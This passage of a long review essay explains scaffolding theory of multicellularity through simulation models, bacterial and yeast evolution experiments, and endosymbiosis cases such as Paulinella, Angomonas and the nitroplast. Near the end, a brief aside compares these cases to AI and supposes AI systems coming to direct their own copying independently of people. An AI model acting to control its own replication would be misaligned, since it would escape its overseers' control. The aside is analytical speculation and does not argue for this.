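The valley follows from the model's rules. At θ = 0.41, particles that share a patch duplicate more often than they leave, so some collectives grow large enough to use all the food. At 0.66, particles that share a patch usually leave, so the group keeps shrinking to one particle. About a third of the time, that particle leaves too, and the remaining food goes unused. In a large patch, the average collective at 0.66 sends out about five propagules, while one at θ = 1 sends out fifty. But a population at 0.41 cannot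 reach 1 through small mutations, because the first increases in θ reduce ρ.

In small patches, crowds have little time to build up before the food runs out, so crowding is no longer an advantage and higher values of θ do better, all the way up to 1. The valley exists only when patches hold more than 39 units.

In their simulations, Doulcier and colleagues let θ settle near 0.41 in large patches, shrank the patches for a time, and then enlarged them again. If θ had crossed the valley by then, it rose to 1 and stayed there. If the small patches had not lasted long enough, it fell back to 0.41. Intermediate durations gave mixed results because mutations arose at different times in different runs. The runs that stayed at 1 show hysteresis, where a system does not return to its old state when its old conditions are restored.

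However, the collectives are tiny. With perfect coordination, a patch never holds more than two particles. Doulcier and colleagues relaxed some assumptions and got groups whose maximum size averaged about four, but the hysteresis tended to disappear when groups became large. This is a serious limitation for a theory meant to explain bodies with many cells. Part of the reason may be that the model gives groups little benefit from being larger, since particles never die while food lasts and newcomers cannot enter occupied patches. A model in which particles could die sooner and newcomers could invade might produce larger groups, but someone would have to show that hysteresis persists in it.

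Doulcier and colleagues state that patches are always present in their model, so removing the scaffold means making the patches large again. The particles evolve a coordinated way of using a patch that outlasts the conditions that favoured it, but they never evolve a way to form a separate group without a patch.

### Three conditions for internalization

From the model, Doulcier and colleagues derived three conditions that must all hold:

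1. In the ordinary environment, life with collective organization and life without it are both stable.
2. Under the scaffold, life without collective organization is unstable.
3. When the scaffold goes, the population has evolved far enough for selection in the ordinary environment to carry it towards collective organization.

The fixed trait fails because it has only one stable value in each environment. Bourrat and colleagues illustrate how a trait could have two. In their example, a patch contains one kind of food that any cell can eat alone and a richer kind that only coordinated cells can use. Cells that start to switch to the richer food may do worse at first. Selection then keeps cells independent, even though coordinated cells would do better.

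An example with invented numbers shows how the conditions work. A trait takes whole-number values from 0 (no collective organization) to 3 (full organization), and each mutation changes it by 1. If several mutants are fitter than the current type, the fittest takes over.

| Trait value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness in the ordinary environment | 5 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Fitness under the scaffold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

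In the ordinary environment, a population at 0 stays there, because mutants at 1 have a fitness of only 3. Under the scaffold, every step upwards increases fitness. If the scaffold is removed when the population is at 1, mutants at 0 and at 2 are both fitter than the current type, but those at 0 are fittest, so the population returns to 0. If the scaffold is removed when the population is at 2, only mutants at 3 are fitter, so the population moves to 3 and stays there.

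The rule that the fittest mutant takes over simplifies real evolution. In a population at 1, a mutant at 2 might arise first and spread, and the population could then move to 3. Chance plays a similar part in the simulations with scaffolds of intermediate duration. Fixed fitness values are also a simplification. Doulcier and colleagues instead used invasion analysis, in which they introduced a rare mutant into a population that had settled at one trait value and calculated whether the mutant's numbers would grow. The mutant's success then depends on the population it enters.

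Internalization doesn't require the collective trait to be the best one available. If the fitness of value 3 in the ordinary environment were 4.5 instead of 6, a population at 3 would still resist mutants at 2 but would lose to immigrants at 0, whose fitness is 5. Similarly, small mutations do not displace the sticky cells in Bourrat's model, but fully fast-growing cells would.

If a trait reverts in an experiment after the scaffold is removed, the scaffold may have been too brief, and a longer trial might succeed. Or there may be no valley, in which case more time would make no difference. To tell which, Doulcier and colleagues suggest trying many patch conditions and looking for an abrupt change in how the population evolves, which would be evidence of a valley.

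### Goldilocks zones

A scaffold can also be a permanent feature of one part of the environment. Doulcier and colleagues simulated 980 patches arranged from rich to poor, each holding 2 to 100 units of food. Propagules could move only between patches of equal or nearly equal richness. The simulation began with uncoordinated particles, at θ = 0.5, in the richest patches.

The particles quickly spread to all the patches that could support them, though the poorest were empty most of the time. In patches with more than 39 units, θ evolved towards 0.41, and in poorer ones it evolved towards 1. Coordinated particles from the poorer patches then moved back into the rich ones and displaced the uncoordinated type. Doulcier and colleagues use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the patches where coordination could first evolve, because they have little enough food to favour coordination but enough to support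 a population.

In the simulation, collectives spread beyond the zone where they evolved. This helps to answer the complaint that scaffolding relies on luck. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) attributes a version of that complaint to Watson and colleagues. Doulcier and colleagues compare Goldilocks zones to hydrothermal vents, which cover a tiny part of the ocean floor but may be where the first cells arose.

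The answer is only partial, because patches with fewer than 39 units made up more than a third of the total. Simulations with much smaller zones would better test whether a rare scaffold is enough. To spread, the new collectives must also survive the loss of a scaffold and either outcompete the ancestral type or live where it cannot. Coordinated particles can do this because they send out fifty propagules from a large patch, while the uncoordinated type sends out fewer than ten. Bourrat's sticky cells probably could not spread into places where fast-growing cells already lived.

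### Scaffolds that respond

Doulcier and colleagues leave out migration into occupied patches but expect that including it could make both scaffolding and internalization harder. Newcomers could bring different trait values into an established collective, much as several founders do.

A larger omission is that the scaffold never reacts to what evolves in it. In Bourrat's model, it ends after 1,500 generations whatever the cells are like by then, and Doulcier and colleagues likewise set the size of the patches. But a scaffold can be alive. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that a patch in their model could represent a host with microbes inside it, and that the model could tie the supply of new patches to the host's life cycle. A real host can also evolve, and might expel harmful microbes before they have crossed the valley or evolve ways of passing on helpful ones. People who copy AI models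 can also change how they copy them in response to what the models do.

Organisms can also produce the scaffold and later absorb it. Bourrat suggests that a barrier of waste around a patch might eventually become part of the collective. He compares this to mollusc shells, which some relatives of squid evolved to carry inside their bodies. Bourrat and colleagues make a similar point about the extracellular matrix, the material between an animal's cells, which is part of the animal's body even though it lies outside every cell.

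In such cases there may be no moment when an outside scaffold disappears. Biologists would also find it harder to test for internalization by returning the environment to its earlier state, because the organisms would have made part of that environment themselves.

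## Laboratory experiments with bacteria and yeast

In the models, cells can evolve any trait that selection favours, as long as small mutations lead to it. Real cells may lack the necessary mutations. To test this, Rainey's laboratory built a version of the pond in which bacteria live in glass vials instead of on reeds.

Researchers grow the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in vials of still broth. As in the pond, oxygen soon runs short below the surface, which favours mutants that can live at the surface. These mutants overproduce a cellulose glue, so their daughter cells stay attached after division and spread into a mat. Biologists call the mat-forming cells wrinkly and the swimming cells smooth, after how their colonies look on agar plates.

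Smooth mutants then arise within the mat. Like the cheats in the pond example, they save the resources needed to make glue and eventually cause the mat to collapse. But they can also serve as propagules if their descendants mutate back to the wrinkly type.

### A life cycle in glass vials

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, made this alternation compulsory. A single wrinkly cell founds a mat in a fresh vial. After six days the experimenters check that the mat is intact, break it up, spread a sample on agar and collect all the smooth colonies. The smooth cells go into a new vial, where they have three days to produce wrinkly cells. The experimenters then pick one colony of the most common wrinkly type to found the next mat.

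A line is a succession of mats, each descended from the one before. It dies out if its mat collapses, if the mat has no smooth cells by day six, or if the smooth cells fail to produce wrinkly ones. At first, both changes of type depended on chance mutations. In a trial run where nobody replaced failed lines, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation. Most failed because their mats had not produced smooth cells in time.

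Hammerschmidt and colleagues set up the main experiment with 15 populations of eight lines each. When a line failed, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population took its place, much as a cell from a surviving mat colonizes a bare reed. About five of the eight lines failed in each generation. The experiment used 2,400 vials over ten generations of mats, and every population still had living lines at the end.

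To measure a line's fitness, the experimenters let it compete with a marked reference strain for one life cycle and counted the new mats each produced. They measured cell fitness as the number of cells in a mat after six days. Line fitness rose over the experiment, while cell fitness fell. The lines had become more reliable at producing whichever cell type the next phase required, but the smooth cells had not evolved to grow faster.

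In a second treatment of the same size, wrinkly cells founded both phases, so smooth cells never served as propagules. Line fitness rose here too, but so did cell fitness, and mats produced smooth cells less often and later than before. Both treatments used single-cell founding and replaced failed lines, so the difference came from the first treatment's requirement to alternate between two types of cell.

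Hammerschmidt and colleagues called the rise in line fitness and fall in cell fitness "fitness decoupling", and took it as evidence that selection had begun to shift from cells to collectives. But as in the patch model, the two measurements cover different periods (six days and a full life cycle). Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey later co-wrote *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, which criticizes the decoupling metaphor. It is safer to say that the lines evolved to complete the life cycle more reliably, but with fewer cells.

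### The genetic switch

The fittest line, line 17, evolved a way to change type quickly. The switch depends on a gene called *wspR*, which codes for an enzyme that makes the signalling molecule c-di-GMP. A high level of this molecule turns on glue production. The gene contains a run of seven guanines (guanine is one of the four letters of DNA). With seven, the enzyme works and the cell is wrinkly. If the cell adds an eighth by mistake when copying its DNA, it misreads the rest of the gene, the enzyme stops working, and the cell is smooth. If a descendant loses the extra guanine, it becomes wrinkly again.

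Cells often make this kind of mistake when copying a run of identical letters, but they normally repair it. Line 17 had a mutation in a repair gene, *mutS*, that left many of the mistakes uncorrected. When Hammerschmidt and colleagues restored the normal *mutS*, the line changed type more slowly and less reliably. The line with the mutation could keep up with a life cycle shortened to 24 hours, but lines without it died out before completing a single generation.

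Over ten generations of mats, the switch evolved in only one of the 15 populations, where it spread to all eight lines. It also depended on earlier mutations. Some kept glue production on unless *wspR* failed, and others had used up alternative routes to the wrinkly type. Most populations still found some way of changing type more reliably.

The switch is a partial internalization of reproduction. To reproduce, a mat has to make propagules, and the propagules have to make a new mat. At the start, a line could do this only if the right mutation occurred by chance in time. In line 17, the cells inherited a switch that made both steps happen regularly. But the experimenters still provided separate vials, carried the cells between them, limited each mat to one founder and set the timetable. By definition, internalization requires the cycle to continue without this help, and they never tested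 whether it would.

### When the propagules mix

Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues (2020) reported a further treatment in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, which they had run at the same time as the earlier ones. It also had 15 populations of eight lines and lasted ten generations, but the experimenters pooled the smooth cells from all the surviving mats in a population and used the mixture to start the second phase in all eight vials. Each new mat still grew from a single wrinkly cell. They used the 2014 results for comparison, so their paper does not independently replicate the earlier finding.

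When propagules were mixed, line fitness did not change significantly, while the number of cells in a mat rose. Lines got better at changing type, but much less than when their propagules stayed separate.

Mixing puts cells from different mats in direct competition, and the most numerous wrinkly type in a vial founds the next mat, so cells that reach high numbers are favoured. Among 15 ancestral lines, those whose wrinkly cells grew to higher densities tended to change type less often (correlation about −0.7), so selection for numbers worked against reliable switching. Mixing also removed much of the variation among vials. If one mat happened to produce smooth cells early, they dominated the pool, and all eight vials started with mostly the same cells. A simulation that included the trade-off between growth and switching reproduced the difference between the two treatments.

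The mixed treatment had single-cell founding, as the patch model does, but that wasn't enough. Propagules from different mats also had to stay apart on the way to a new place. That is a problem for the pond example. Smooth cells from different mats would meet in the open water, so the pond is more like the treatment that failed than the one that succeeded.

Rose and colleagues acknowledge this. They suggest that soil pores might keep propagules apart, or that very nutrient-poor water might hold so few cells that they seldom compete. Many living organisms do release competing propagules, such as marine invertebrates that shed sperm and eggs into the water. Rose and colleagues think such life cycles evolved later, once the organisms were integrated enough to tolerate the competition. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

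### Ten more generations

Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages*, asked whether the switch remained useful. They put line 17 and a version of it with the normal *mutS* restored through ten more generations of the same life cycle. They grew 48 lines of each version in standard vials and 48 in wide ones, where a mat had to cover about four times the area. In the first generation, 40 of the 96 mats in wide vials collapsed, compared with 3 of the 96 in standard vials.

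In standard vials, lines with the switch seldom died out, and half of the founding lines were still intact at the end. Lines without the switch often died out. Some of those that survived were fitter than the ancestor, and others were less fit. Doulcier and colleagues attribute most of what happened in this treatment to chance.

Nearly all lines without the switch died out in wide vials. In the second generation, one of them acquired a mutation in *mutL*, another repair gene, and every line alive at the end descended from that line. The mutation made smooth cells much more likely to produce wrinkly ones. Reversing the mutation in one genotype confirmed that it was the main cause of the improvement.

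Faulty DNA repair evolved as a way of changing type in two experiments, through different genes. This makes the first switch seem less likely to be a fluke, although the second experiment started from bacteria with the same history. Faulty repair also affects the whole genome. Lines in the treatment where the *mutL* mutation arose accumulated about 29 mutations per generation, while lines with normal repair in standard vials accumulated about one.

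The lines that began with the switch in standard vials formed less durable mats and changed type less reliably after the third generation. Doulcier and colleagues suggest that because few lines were dying, there was little selection among lines, and selection among the cells within each line eroded the traits that had helped lines survive. They did not test this directly. If they are right, the switch needs continued selection from outside to keep working reliably, so it is less likely to last without the scaffold.

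*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) reports a more precise switch. Lines had to alternate between making cellulose and not making it, and those that failed to change died out. According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, one line evolved a short repeated sequence, within a regulatory gene, that mutates very easily and reversibly. Some disease-causing bacteria have similar sequences. A mutation-prone site like this should do less damage than faulty repair, because it raises the mutation rate in one place instead of throughout the genome.

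Animals and plants make different types of cell by turning genes on and off as they develop, rather than by mutation. The life-cycle experiments gave this kind of control little chance to evolve, because the experimenters identified each type by how its colonies looked on agar. In *Evolution of developmental regulation in a simple multicellular life cycle*, Summers (2023) used a new experiment to explore whether developmental control could evolve instead. Doulcier and colleagues, citing work not yet published, say that lines evolve such control when the experimenters select propagules by their ability to disperse. That would be a much closer parallel to the life cycle of a multicellular organism.

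The laboratory's more recent work is about dispersal within a single environment. *No lone winners* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2026) describes how bacteria at the surface of the broth diversify by switching between dispersing and staying put. The signalling molecule c-di-GMP controls this switching, as it does in line 17.

### Communities of red and green cells

Rainey also describes an experiment on heredity in communities of two types of cell. Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell put equal numbers of red and green *P. fluorescens* into each of 60 small wells. The cells were genetically identical except for a fluorescent protein, and an even mix looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the experimenters kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and discarded the rest. They transferred two samples of about 100 cells from each remaining community, each into its own fresh well, which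 brought the number of communities back to 60. In a control, they chose the 30 communities at random.

After 35 cycles of random choice, green cells had taken over every community because they grew faster than red ones. With selection for yellow, the communities stayed mixed because selection among communities outweighed the advantage of green cells within them.

The cells did nothing to keep the mix even. An offspring community resembled its parent only because its founders came from it, and random sampling of the founders could still change the mix. About a quarter of samples of 100 cells from an even mix will contain fewer than 45 or more than 55 green cells. Green cells then increase their share as the community grows. The experimenters compensated by discarding the communities that had drifted furthest from an even mix.

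The experiment therefore shows that imposed heredity can be good enough for selection among communities to work, but not that the cells come to produce that heredity themselves. Rainey predicts that continued selection would favour interactions between red and green cells that make offspring communities resemble their parents more closely. For example, the two types might attach to each other, or one might engulf the other. To support this, he cites the 2020 model of communities, in which, he says, the resemblance persisted after the scaffold was gone.

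To check the prediction, the experimenters could start choosing communities at random after many cycles of selection for yellow. If green cells then took over as quickly as in the control, the cells would have internalized nothing. If the communities stayed yellow for much longer, or indefinitely, the cells would have internalized at least some of the work of keeping them yellow.

### Snowflake yeast

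William Ratcliff and colleagues supplied much less in their experiments with yeast. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity* (2012), they grew single-celled baker's yeast in shaken tubes of broth. Each day they let the yeast settle and moved only the yeast at the bottom into fresh broth. Clusters sink faster than single cells, so the procedure favoured any mutant that formed clusters. Within 60 days, snowflake-shaped clusters dominated all ten populations.

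The clusters form because new cells stay attached to the cells they budded from. As a cluster grows, its branches become crowded, and eventually one breaks off and grows into a new cluster. All the cells in that branch descend from the cell at its base. The way the cells are joined therefore leads to both reproduction and a kind of genetic bottleneck. The yeast later evolved higher rates of programmed cell death, and Ratcliff and colleagues argued that dead cells provide weak points where branches can break. Rainey mentions this reuse of a single-cell trait.

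| | Bacterial mats | Red and green communities | Snowflake yeast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What keeps groups separate | Glass vials | Wells in a plate | The way cells attach; clusters share a tube |
| How a new group starts | Experimenters transfer propagules, then one wrinkly colony | Experimenters transfer about 100 cells | A branch breaks off |
| Why offspring resemble parents | One founder for each mat | Founders come from the parent community | A branch descends from one cell |
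| What decides which groups continue | Completing the life cycle, then chance | Closeness to an even mix | Speed of settling |

In the yeast experiment, the environment favoured cells that lived in groups, but the groups could reproduce because of traits the cells already had. It is unclear how often cells have such traits. Sticking together was enough for yeast groups to reproduce. Daughter cells of *P. fluorescens* also stick together, forming mats, but the mats collapse without leaving new ones unless smooth cells disperse. Yeast may also be an unusually favourable case because its ancestors include multicellular fungi.

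The yeast results also raise a doubt about one of Hammerschmidt and colleagues' conclusions. They compare their treatment without smooth propagules to reproduction by fragmentation, and argue that fragmentation gives selection little chance to create a new kind of individual, because whatever helps the group also helps its cells. Snowflake clusters reproduce by fragmentation, yet they evolved more cell death, which is bad for the cells that die. This can evolve because close relatives of the dead cells benefit, but it means that groups that fragment may have more potential to become new kinds of individuals than the bacterial experiment suggests.

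### Has anyone removed the scaffold?

No experiment described so far has removed a scaffold and shown that the collectives go on reproducing without it. In all the life-cycle experiments with *P. fluorescens*, the experimenters kept moving cells between vials until the end. The trial run in which they did not replace failed lines did not test this either, because those lines had not yet adapted to the life cycle and still depended on the transfers. Rose and colleagues expect well-integrated collectives to survive without the scaffold, but they cite the patch model for this, not an experiment.

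*Bacteria evolve macroscopic multicellularity* by Chavhan, Dey and Lind (2023) comes closer. The bacteria evolved to form large clusters. The experimenters imposed a life cycle by breaking up a small piece of each cluster and transferring it to fresh broth, where it grew into a new cluster. They then put an evolved strain in an arena where it could reach fresh food without being transferred, and the old clusters gave rise to new ones. A second strain did the same in another arena, at both the usual salt level and a high one.

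These clusters reproduced without the transfers that had been part of their evolution, which is more than anyone has shown for the mats. But completing a life cycle does not show that they could sustain it for many generations in competition with single cells. The clusters may also have been able to spread this way from the start, in which case they internalized nothing. Running the same test on strains from several stages of the experiment would help show whether the ability evolved during it.

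*De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* describes a longer-running study. Five populations of a single-celled green alga lived with predators for 50 weeks, about 750 generations. Two of them evolved simple multicellular forms, while none of the control populations did. The multicellular strains kept their form for four years in the laboratory without predators. Some formed clusters of eight cells and appeared to pass through a single-celled stage.

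This shows that group life can outlast the conditions that favoured it. However, the predators were not a scaffold in the sense used by Bourrat and colleagues, because they made groups advantageous but did not divide the algae into groups or start new ones. The strains also lived apart from their single-celled ancestors, which might otherwise have outcompeted them, as single cells of *Desmodesmus* outcompete colonies when there are no water fleas.

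To test the mats properly, experimenters would put evolved lines in a shared tank with places to attach and leave them to disperse on their own. They would track which mats founded which, and whether the new mats resembled their parents for many generations. They would also need to run the same test with the ancestral bacteria. Line 17 seems likely to do poorly, because its propagules would mix in the water and its switch seems to deteriorate when few lines die. Lines with developmental control might do better, particularly if their propagules stayed together until they had begun to form a new mat.

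## Evidence from endosymbiosis

Nobody has yet shown that the bacterial mats can reproduce without an experimenter to move their cells, but another kind of collective has been evolving in nature for much longer. In endosymbiosis, one organism lives inside another, and some of these partnerships have become so close that the two reproduce as a unit, as cells and their mitochondria do. These are egalitarian transitions, so the question is how the two partners came to reproduce together.

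To persist, the inner partner has to divide, and its copies have to reach the host's offspring. It also needs proteins, and some genome has to carry the genes for them. A free-living bacterium divides, makes its proteins and keeps its genes without help. In an endosymbiosis, the host can take over each of these functions, though not necessarily all at once.

### Mitochondria and plastids

Mitochondria and plastids (organelles such as chloroplasts) descend from bacteria that began living inside other cells over a billion years ago. Genes in the host's nucleus now control most of their protein content, metabolism and division, according to *Host-encoded ETP2 is involved in recruiting the dynamin-like protein ETP9* (Maurya, Cadena and colleagues, 2025). Human mitochondria, for example, still carry genes for 13 of their proteins, while nuclear genes encode more than a thousand others.

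Plastids show how a host can take over an endosymbiont's division. A free-living bacterium divides with the help of a protein called FtsZ, which forms a ring inside the cell and organizes the building of a new wall across the middle. Plastids still have an FtsZ ring inside, but they also have an outer ring made of a protein from the dynamin family. The two rings tighten together. In plants, the genes for both proteins are in the nucleus, so a plastid cannot divide without proteins from its host.

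These organelles are too old to reveal which function moved first. Younger partnerships are more useful for that.

### An amoeba that became photosynthetic

*Paulinella* is a group of amoebae, some of which live by photosynthesis. The ancestor of the photosynthetic ones took in a cyanobacterium, a photosynthetic bacterium, about 90 to 140 million years ago, long after plastids arose. The bacterium's descendants are sausage-shaped bodies called chromatophores, and each photosynthetic amoeba has one or two. *Natural selection drove metabolic specialization of the chromatophore* puts the chromatophore genome at about a million DNA letters, roughly a third the size of a free-living relative's. Plastid genomes rarely exceed 200,000 letters.

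*Taming the perils of photosynthesis by eukaryotes* reports that the host amoeba's nucleus encodes about a third of the chromatophore's proteins, which the amoeba makes and transports into the chromatophore. Only some of the genes for these proteins came from the chromatophore. Others were already the host's own or came from other organisms, so a host can begin supplying proteins without first acquiring its partner's genes.

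Chromatophores appear unable to survive alone, and the amoeba seems to direct their division and their passage to daughter cells. *Loss of key endosymbiont genes may facilitate early host control* (2022) proposes a mechanism for this control. In two strains, the chromatophore genome lacks genes for copying DNA and for making its building blocks. The amoeba's nucleus carries many of these genes, with signals that direct their proteins to the chromatophore. A host that supplies such proteins could control when the chromatophore replicates. But this evidence comes from where the genes are located, and some of the genome data were incomplete. Blocking the proteins in living cells would be a better test.

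The chromatophore has also come to multiply more slowly than its free-living relatives can. *Paulinella* takes five to seven days to double even in rich medium, while those relatives can double more than 1.4 times a day, according to *Evidence of a putative CO2 delivery system to the chromatophore*. If each amoeba keeps the same number of chromatophores, the difference is at least sevenfold.

### Host proteins that divide a bacterium

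Experimenters have tested host control directly in *Angomonas deanei*, a single-celled organism that lives in the guts of insects. Each cell contains one bacterium, whose ancestor entered the host lineage about 40 to 120 million years ago. *The Bacterium Endosymbiont of Crithidia deanei Undergoes Coordinated Division* (Motta, Catta-Preta and colleagues, 2010), which uses an older name for the species, showed by microscopy that the bacterium divides at a fixed point in the cell's life, before the nucleus does. Each daughter cell therefore gets one bacterium. But the order of events doesn't show which partner controls the timing.

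The bacterium has kept FtsZ but lost most of the other genes that bacteria need to divide. The host makes a dynamin-like protein, ETP9, which forms a ring around the bacterium where it will split. Researchers could not produce host cells that lacked both copies of the ETP9 gene, which suggests that the cells need it to live. When they reduced the amount of ETP9, the bacterium still made FtsZ rings but did not divide properly, and it grew into a long filament inside a distorted host cell.

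Maurya, Cadena and colleagues then studied a second host protein, ETP2. When they reduced its level, ETP9 no longer formed its ring, although FtsZ rings still appeared. When they reduced ETP9 instead, ETP2 still formed rings. ETP2 therefore helps bring ETP9 to the site where its ring forms. They also disrupted both copies of the ETP2 gene and examined 425 cells. About 32% contained filaments, 20% had lost their bacterium and 45% looked normal. The normal cells may have survived because a fragment of ETP2 remained, or because ETP9 can sometimes reach that site without ETP2.

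In the other 3%, two host cells had almost separated but were still joined by a single undivided bacterium. The host can therefore fail to divide because the bacterium has failed to. The same disruption had no visible effect on a strain without bacteria, so the damage depended on the bacterium's presence. Bacterial proteins probably also still determine where the FtsZ ring forms. Host and bacterium share control of division, though the bacterium can no longer complete division alone.

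The host supplies very few other proteins. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration* (2026) found 430 proteins in or at the bacterium, only 11 of which are encoded in the host's nucleus. Biologists know of only one bacterial gene that has moved into the host's genome, and its product works elsewhere in the cell. So in *Angomonas*, the host gained influence over division while the bacterium still made nearly all its own proteins.

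Some of the proteins that the host uses to control its bacterium seem to be modified versions of ones it already had. ETP9 probably arose from a copy of a protein that helps to divide mitochondria. Even a small change to a protein can apparently give a host considerable control, as in *Novymonas esmeraldas*, a related organism that acquired a different bacterium. In its relatives, one protein sits in the membrane around the nucleus. The *Novymonas* version has an extra stretch of about 25 amino acids, and it goes to the bacterium instead and controls its position and number, according to the review *You can go your own way* (2025).

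### The nitroplast

The marine alga *Braarudosphaera bigelowii* contains a cyanobacterium called UCYN-A, which turns nitrogen gas into a form the alga can use. In *Nitrogen-fixing organelle in a marine alga*, Coale, Loconte and colleagues (2024) argued that UCYN-A has become an organelle and named it the nitroplast. *Living together* (2026), a review of endosymbiosis in single-celled organisms, counts it as the fourth known organelle of bacterial origin, after mitochondria and two kinds of photosynthetic organelle.

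Coale and colleagues classified UCYN-A as an organelle mainly because it imports proteins encoded by the alga's genome and divides in step with the alga's other organelles. They established the timing of division with soft X-ray tomography, which builds three-dimensional images of the inside of cells. The Advanced Light Source's *Symbiotic Nitrogen-Fixing Microbe Evolves into Organelle* (2024), a summary from the laboratory that took the images, concludes that the host controls UCYN-A's division and so ensures that daughter cells inherit it.

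Protein import is good evidence of dependence, but the timing is weaker evidence of host control. Two partners that feed each other might stay synchronized because neither can outgrow its food supply. An experiment like the ones on ETP2 would help rule this out. The evidence also comes from only one type of UCYN-A, and biologists have proposed up to eight.

The partnership may also be less stable than the one between a cell and its mitochondria. *Unstable Relationship Between Braarudosphaera bigelowii (= Chrysochromulina parkeae) and Its Nitrogen-Fixing Endosymbiont* (2021) describes the partnership as unstable.

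| | Plastids | *Paulinella* | *Angomonas* | UCYN-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division of the partner | Needs host proteins | Host probably controls DNA copying | Needs host and bacterial proteins | In step with the host's organelles |
| Passage to offspring | With host division | With host division | One bacterium per daughter cell | With host division |
| Proteins from the host | Most | About a third | 11 of 430 identified | Some |
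| Genome left in the partner | Rarely over 200,000 letters | About 1 million letters | About 800,000 letters | Much reduced |

The order in which the functions moved varied. The bacterium in *Angomonas* has a smaller genome than the chromatophore but imports a much smaller share of its proteins. *Angomonas* also shows that a host can influence its partner's reproduction with only a few proteins that act at the right step, without first taking over most of the partner's genes.

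### Bacteria implanted into a fungus

All these partnerships were already old when biologists found them. To watch one begin, Giger, Ernst and colleagues used a microscopic hollow needle to inject the bacterium *Mycetohabitans rhizoxinica* into the fungus *Rhizopus microsporus* (*Inducing novel endosymbioses by implanting bacteria in fungi*, 2024). Some strains of this fungus naturally contain the bacterium, but the strain they injected normally has none.

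The bacteria carried a fluorescent protein, so a cell-sorting machine could pick out the spores that contained them. At first, only 0.01% of spores contained bacteria, and 6.3% of those germinated, compared with 63% of spores without bacteria. In each of ten rounds, the experimenters picked out the spores with bacteria, grew them and collected the spores they produced. By the end, up to 24.1% of spores contained bacteria, and these germinated about as well as spores without bacteria.

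Giger and colleagues multiplied the two percentages to get a fitness index, the share of all spores that both carried bacteria and could germinate. The index began at about 0.0006% and averaged 14% in the tenth round, more than 20,000 times higher.

To test which partner had adapted, the researchers then put bacteria from the original stock into the evolved fungus. Of the spores with bacteria, 88% germinated, compared with 39% for the original pair. In the next round, 51% of the new pair's spores contained bacteria, compared with 29% for the fully evolved pair. Sequencing found nine common mutations in the fungus and none in the bacterium. The sequencing method could have missed large rearrangements of DNA, but the pairing and sequencing results both suggest that the fungus adapted more than the bacterium. Evolved spores also contained fewer bacteria, which probably helped them germinate.

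Finally, they stopped sorting. In the original pair, the share of spores carrying bacteria fell below one in 100,000 within one round, while the evolved pair lasted four or five rounds. The life-cycle experiments with mats lacked this kind of test. The evolved fungus had become much better at passing on the bacteria but had not internalized enough of the sorter's work to keep them. Most of its spores still lacked bacteria, and the sorter had been discarding those.

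Gassler, Giger and colleagues (2025), in *Induced endosymbiosis between a fungus and bacterium*, repeated the procedure with *Ralstonia pickettii*, which normally lives free in soil and water. This bacterium behaved more like an infection. In three injections, only 3% to 11% of the first spores with bacteria germinated, compared with about 52% for the uninjected fungus. The experimenters continued one injection for 20 rounds. Germination improved, and the activity of many of the fungus's defence genes moved back towards normal between rounds 10 and 20.

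Gassler and colleagues describe this as a shift from antagonism to commensalism, in which one partner benefits and the other is unharmed. That description seems too favorable, because the fungus still did worse with the bacteria than without them. In one test at round 20, spores with bacteria germinated 42% of the time, against 67% for those without, and the fungus took about 112 minutes to double instead of 98.

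They also starved spores for up to 28 days and found that those from later rounds kept their bacteria while those from earlier rounds lost them. They interpret this as greater tolerance to starvation. But after 28 days, only one of 288 round-20 spores germinated, compared with 18 of 192 round-2 spores, which no longer had detectable bacteria. The early fungus apparently did better without its bacteria, so a closer partnership can be worse for the host when conditions change.

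### Who gains control of reproduction

As endosymbionts evolved into organelles, the combined organism gained control over its reproduction, but the endosymbionts lost control over theirs. Mitochondria, for example, did not become self-directing, even though they are part of a very successful reproducing unit.

This matters for comparisons with AI, including Rainey's suggestion that humans might come to play the mitochondrion's role. Organelles are a precedent for a composite that directs its own reproduction and for an independent partner that becomes dependent, but not for a dependent part that becomes independent. AI models start out dependent, because people copy them and they have never lived and reproduced alone. If AI systems came to direct their own copying, they would be moving in the opposite direction from the bacteria that became organelles.

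The inner partner usually loses more genes than the host. Once the host supplies a protein, mutations that disable the partner's own version do little harm, so the gene can disappear. After enough losses, the partner can't leave. The host keeps more of its genes because it still has to find food and divide in the outside world.

The host can also be the partner that loses an ability and becomes dependent. In the natural partnership between *Rhizopus* and *Mycetohabitans*, the fungus normally can't make spores without the bacterium. The bacterium can still grow alone in the laboratory and can reinfect a fungus that researchers have cured of it. *Endosymbiotic interactions in the fungal kingdom* (2026) gives the bacterium's genome as about 3.75 million letters, far more than that of the symbiont in *Angomonas*.

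Even so, the bacterium does not carry out the fungus's reproduction by itself, since the fungus still forms the spores. The fungus may not have permanently lost the ability to do this without the bacterium. *Light restores sporulation in Rhizopus microsporus cured of its endosymbionts* (2026) reports that exposure to light can restore sporulation. To tell which partner becomes dependent, we therefore need to know which steps each can still carry out alone, as well as which one lives inside the other.

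### Is the host a scaffold?

Models and experiments on scaffolding have mostly concerned fraternal transitions. For egalitarian ones, Bourrat and colleagues suggest studying one partner as a living scaffold for the other. For a bacterium, a host cell resembles a patch in that it has a boundary and limited resources. The host's offspring may receive only a few bacteria, which creates a bottleneck. The bacteria in one host are then a collective that the host helps to reproduce.

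Selection can also favor restraint inside a host, as it does in the patch model when dispersal is late. In the fungus, spores packed with bacteria germinated less often, so bacteria that multiplied too much were less likely to reach the next generation.

But in the patch model only the cells evolve, whereas in Giger and colleagues' experiment the mutations appeared in the fungus, which plays the role of the patch. A host can evolve to tolerate its partner, limit it or wall it off. Unlike a tidal pool, the fungus could also reproduce before the bacteria arrived. Scaffolding theory was meant to explain how collectives without any means of reproduction first acquire one, but in endosymbiosis the collective can use the one the host already has.

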